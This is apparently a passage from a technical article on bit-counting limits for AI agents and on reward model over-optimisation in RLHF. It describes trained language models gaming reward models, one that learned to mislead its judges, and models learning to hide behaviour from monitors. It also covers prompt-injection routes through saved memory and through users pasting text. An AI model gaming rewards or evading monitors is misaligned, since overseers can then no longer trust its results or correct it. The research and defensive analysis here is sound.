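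*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system for running AI agents at Amazon, uses message length to limit how much private information an agent can disclose. One agent can read a project's private source code but has no internet access. A second agent can search the web but can't see the code, and the two communicate only by internal mail. If the first agent sends a single request of exactly k bytes, the request reveals at most 8k bits about the code, however much the second agent then sends to websites. A request such as "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods" fits into 64 bytes, so it reveals at most 512 bits. Shorter requests need padding, because their length would otherwise carry information too. The timing and number of messages can also reveal information, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total disclosed.

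A 512-bit limit on leakage protects most of a large body of code, although it leaves room for four 128-bit keys. The same limit on influence would be useless, because 512 bits is 64 bytes, which is enough for an instruction to pay a different account. TRIDENT therefore seals free text and counts the bits in a short answer by the number of possible values.

L3M does much the same when an agent needs information from a public bug report. A separate model with no permissions reads the report, and a program reduces the model's answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating a failure as "unclear". Each report can therefore influence the agent by at most log₂3 (about 1.58) bits. A yes/no question in TRIDENT also has three possible outcomes (yes, no and failure), but TRIDENT counts it as two bits because it counts the answer and the failure report separately.

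Counting bits by the number of choices can also limit disclosure. In a planned extension of L3M, an agent with internet access offers 256 options and the private agent picks one, which reveals at most eight bits. The extension would also keep running totals for each kind of private data. If an agent has read 64 bytes of payroll data and sent two 50-byte messages, it can have disclosed at most 64 bytes of that data, the smaller of the 64 bytes read and the 100 bytes sent.

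### What resets between tasks

TRIDENT's budgets cover a single task. Several agents working on the same task share one pair of budgets, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing her text among them. But the next task starts with new budgets, just as Apple's devices started each day with a new budget. If an attacker can get an email into each of 100 tasks, her total influence can reach 100 times the budget for a single task. A limit of one payment per task would likewise allow 100 payments across those tasks.

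The monitor tracks which files and records agents wrote in earlier tasks and treats them as untrusted when a new task starts. This matters because an agent may save an attacker's text, perhaps in a summary, and read it again weeks later. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) studies such attacks and points out that the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask for in the later session. Under TRIDENT, the planner in that session could learn about the saved text only through charged answers.

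Untrusted text can still get around the monitor through the user. When a task ends, TRIDENT may show the user the contents of sealed fields. If the user pastes them into the next request, they reach the planner as trusted instructions and add nothing to the bit count. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M has no control over this route either.

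## A reward model queried throughout training

TRIDENT limits how much outside text can change an agent's behaviour. A reward model has the opposite purpose, because its scores are supposed to change the language model that receives them. To build one, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains the reward model to predict which answer they prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

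1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward model's score. An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons.

The language model then writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model writes the next batch. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats the cycle many times, so the reward model's earlier scores influence which answers it scores later.

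Suppose longer answers were usually better in the comparisons people made, and the reward model therefore scores them higher. Training then makes answers longer than any that people compared. The extra length no longer helps readers, but the scores keep rising. This stage of training, in which the reward model's scores rise while the quality they are supposed to measure falls, is called over-optimisation. The secret is which answers the reward model overrates. Each score gives the training algorithm a little information about those answers, even if nobody is looking for them or intends harm.

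### Measuring how far the model has moved

Researchers track training with KL divergence, which compares how probable each answer is now with how probable it was at the start. If the model now gives answer y with probability π(y), and originally gave it with probability π₀(y), the KL divergence is

Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

ADLER's ledger applies the same formula to a single token. If a model used to answer "yes" to a question half the time and now always does, it has moved by ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or one bit.

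A developer can also use a reward model without any training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. To find the KL divergence, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. A single answer has a uniformly random rank, while the rank of the best of n has probability density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the usual figure,

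ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the figure, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one. The best of 1,000 samples is almost certain to be the preferred answer, but the true KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats. The figure is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the n samples almost never include a repeat, as with long texts.

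KL divergence is an average, so it limits rare answers only weakly. Picking the best of 1,000 answers can't make any answer more than 1,000 times as likely, because that answer must be among the 1,000 the model writes. If the model writes a certain harmful answer one time in a million, a user receives it at most one time in a thousand. But a trained model with the same KL divergence as this method, 5.9 nats, could give that answer up to 48% of the time.

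### The experiments of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against a smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

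The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results well:

- for the best of n answers, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation erodes it. Under these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks for best-of-n, and at about seven times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

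Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Language model size mattered less than the researchers expected, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

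Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the comparisons, such as very long ones. Random errors in the scores can't explain it. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any increase in the score is real, so these errors make the gains smaller than they appear but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

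### What later work confirmed and changed

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

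Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A model with a KL divergence of at most K can then improve on average by at most

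σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the original model can't raise this limit.

| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Largest useful KL divergence | Largest average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ |

Ten thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about two thirds. The bound covers every way of using the comparisons, so querying a reward model trained on them more often can't overcome it. (The theory leaves out anything a real reward model knows from its earlier training on ordinary text.)

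Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), which fitted much better than M or √M. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the rule on models that change during training.

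A reward model's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the language model with the higher peak rating (961 versus 803 with judges of 4 billion parameters). The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Among the judges that answered at once, larger ones gave better results, even when they were larger than the language model they were training.

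*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold model. Judges that didn't reason led to severe over-optimisation at every size, though it began later with larger judges. With judges that reasoned, the gold score kept rising, which looked like success. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the language model had learned to mislead the judges instead of helping the user.

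The gold model gave these answers high scores, although it had not scored any of them during training. GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, also preferred the trained model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The model whose answers misled both judges had only 8 billion parameters. A rising gold score is therefore no longer good evidence that answers are improving, unless people also read them.

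### How many bits training absorbs

A training run can learn a lot about a reward model's mistakes because it receives so many scores. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that common reinforcement learning methods absorb about one bit per episode. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, which may contain thousands of tokens but receives only one reward. The table applies this estimate to two training runs that the article discusses.

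| Feedback | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Counting bound gives no guarantee (blind chance of one in a billion) | 30 |
| One training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 |
| A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each | 320,000 |
| A million episodes | 1,000,000 |
| The whole DeepSeek-R1-Zero run | 5.3 million |

A million episodes carry more than 30,000 times as many bits as the counting bound allows, and one step of DeepSeek's run exceeds that limit. These figures are rough, because a graded score can carry more than one bit and a predictable score carries less. But even if 99.9% of the information were redundant, a million episodes would still provide 1,000 bits.

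A million bits is very little for a language model. Thinking Machines found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well when it trained about 3 million added parameters as when it trained all 8 billion of the model's parameters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, suggests why so few bits have such large effects. Most of what a model learns from predicting ordinary text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a reward directly concerns success at the task. A model that already has most of the necessary skills may therefore improve greatly within ten training steps. The essay assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward model overrates certain answers, training should be just as efficient at finding those.

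A reward model's scores can't reveal more about what people want than the comparisons it learned from. In the 2022 experiments, the reward models learned from up to 90,000 comparisons, each containing at most one bit, so even a million scores could contain at most 90,000 bits about the gold model's preferences. Further scores can only reveal more about the reward model, including its mistakes. An attacker who queries a copy of a safety filter is in a similar position, except that she can check her findings against the real filter.

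### Penalties and early stopping

Developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each score to keep the language model close to its starting point. On average, this penalty is proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, but warned that this might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation.

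The penalty also has a theoretical weakness. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly scores 10,000 and all others score about zero. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time has an average score of 100, yet its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if very large errors are common enough, a model can reach any average score this way without being more useful than when it started. The reward models they tested didn't appear to have such errors, so the over-optimisation in the experiments probably has other causes. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward might have such errors.

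Stopping early works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, stopping at the peak would have kept the gold rating at 803 instead of letting it fall to 501 by the end. The reward model's own scores can't show when to stop, because they usually keep rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with human judgements not used in training.

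Using such judgements to choose a stopping point reveals little about them. Raychev and colleagues usually evaluated 47 versions of the language model per run, so choosing one reveals fewer than six bits. A developer who uses the same judgements to choose among versions in hundreds of runs faces the problem of a reused test set. The check must also be better than the reward model at recognising bad answers. In the runs of Liu and colleagues with reasoning judges, the gold score never showed that training should stop.

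### Several reward models and fresh labels

Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a new reward model in each of four rounds. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was not significantly better than using only the latest one. Both averaging and taking the lowest score worked better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with models of 70 million.

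Fresh labels deal more directly with unfamiliar answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model becomes unreliable at high scores because the answers it learned from came from the original language model and were mostly of lower quality. Developers can ask people to compare the improved model's answers, then retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total movement d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by

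β × d × ln k.

Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf and colleagues tested the approach with a gold model in place of people. Four rounds of labels greatly reduced over-optimisation. At a KL divergence above about 200 nats, the gold score became negative after one round but stayed positive after four. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones.

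They also compared ways to start each round. Returning to the original language model was the most reliable, while a model that had already over-optimised rarely recovered if training continued from it. Replacing a reward model therefore differs from replacing the questions in a hidden test, because a language model keeps the behaviour it learned from the old reward model, and the new one may overrate some of the same answers.

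The main drawback is the cost of human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, repeated updates to the reward model during training, using information from the language model. The argument about information above implies that updates without new human judgements can help a reward model apply what it has already learned to new answers, but can't add information about what people want.

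### Monitors kept out of training

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found this effect when the monitor's verdict was part of the reward. Developers can therefore withhold some monitors' verdicts from the training algorithm.

This separation is not always enough. Liu and colleagues' gold model gave no scores during the language model's training, but the judges that did had learned to imitate its reasoning and may have acquired its weaknesses. A separate monitor protects better if it uses different data and methods from the reward model. Even that may not be enough, because the answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

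Developers also act on what a monitor reports. Suppose a developer discards any finished model that the monitor flags and trains another, changing only the random choices in training. She stops when a model passes or after ten attempts. There are 11 possible outcomes, so the monitor's verdicts convey at most 3.5 bits. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful model that the monitor misses, the chance that she accepts such a model is at most one in a hundred.

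The calculation no longer holds if she studies the flagged behaviour and adds similar cases to the training data. The next model may then pass without behaving better elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Anthropic's fictional dilemmas.
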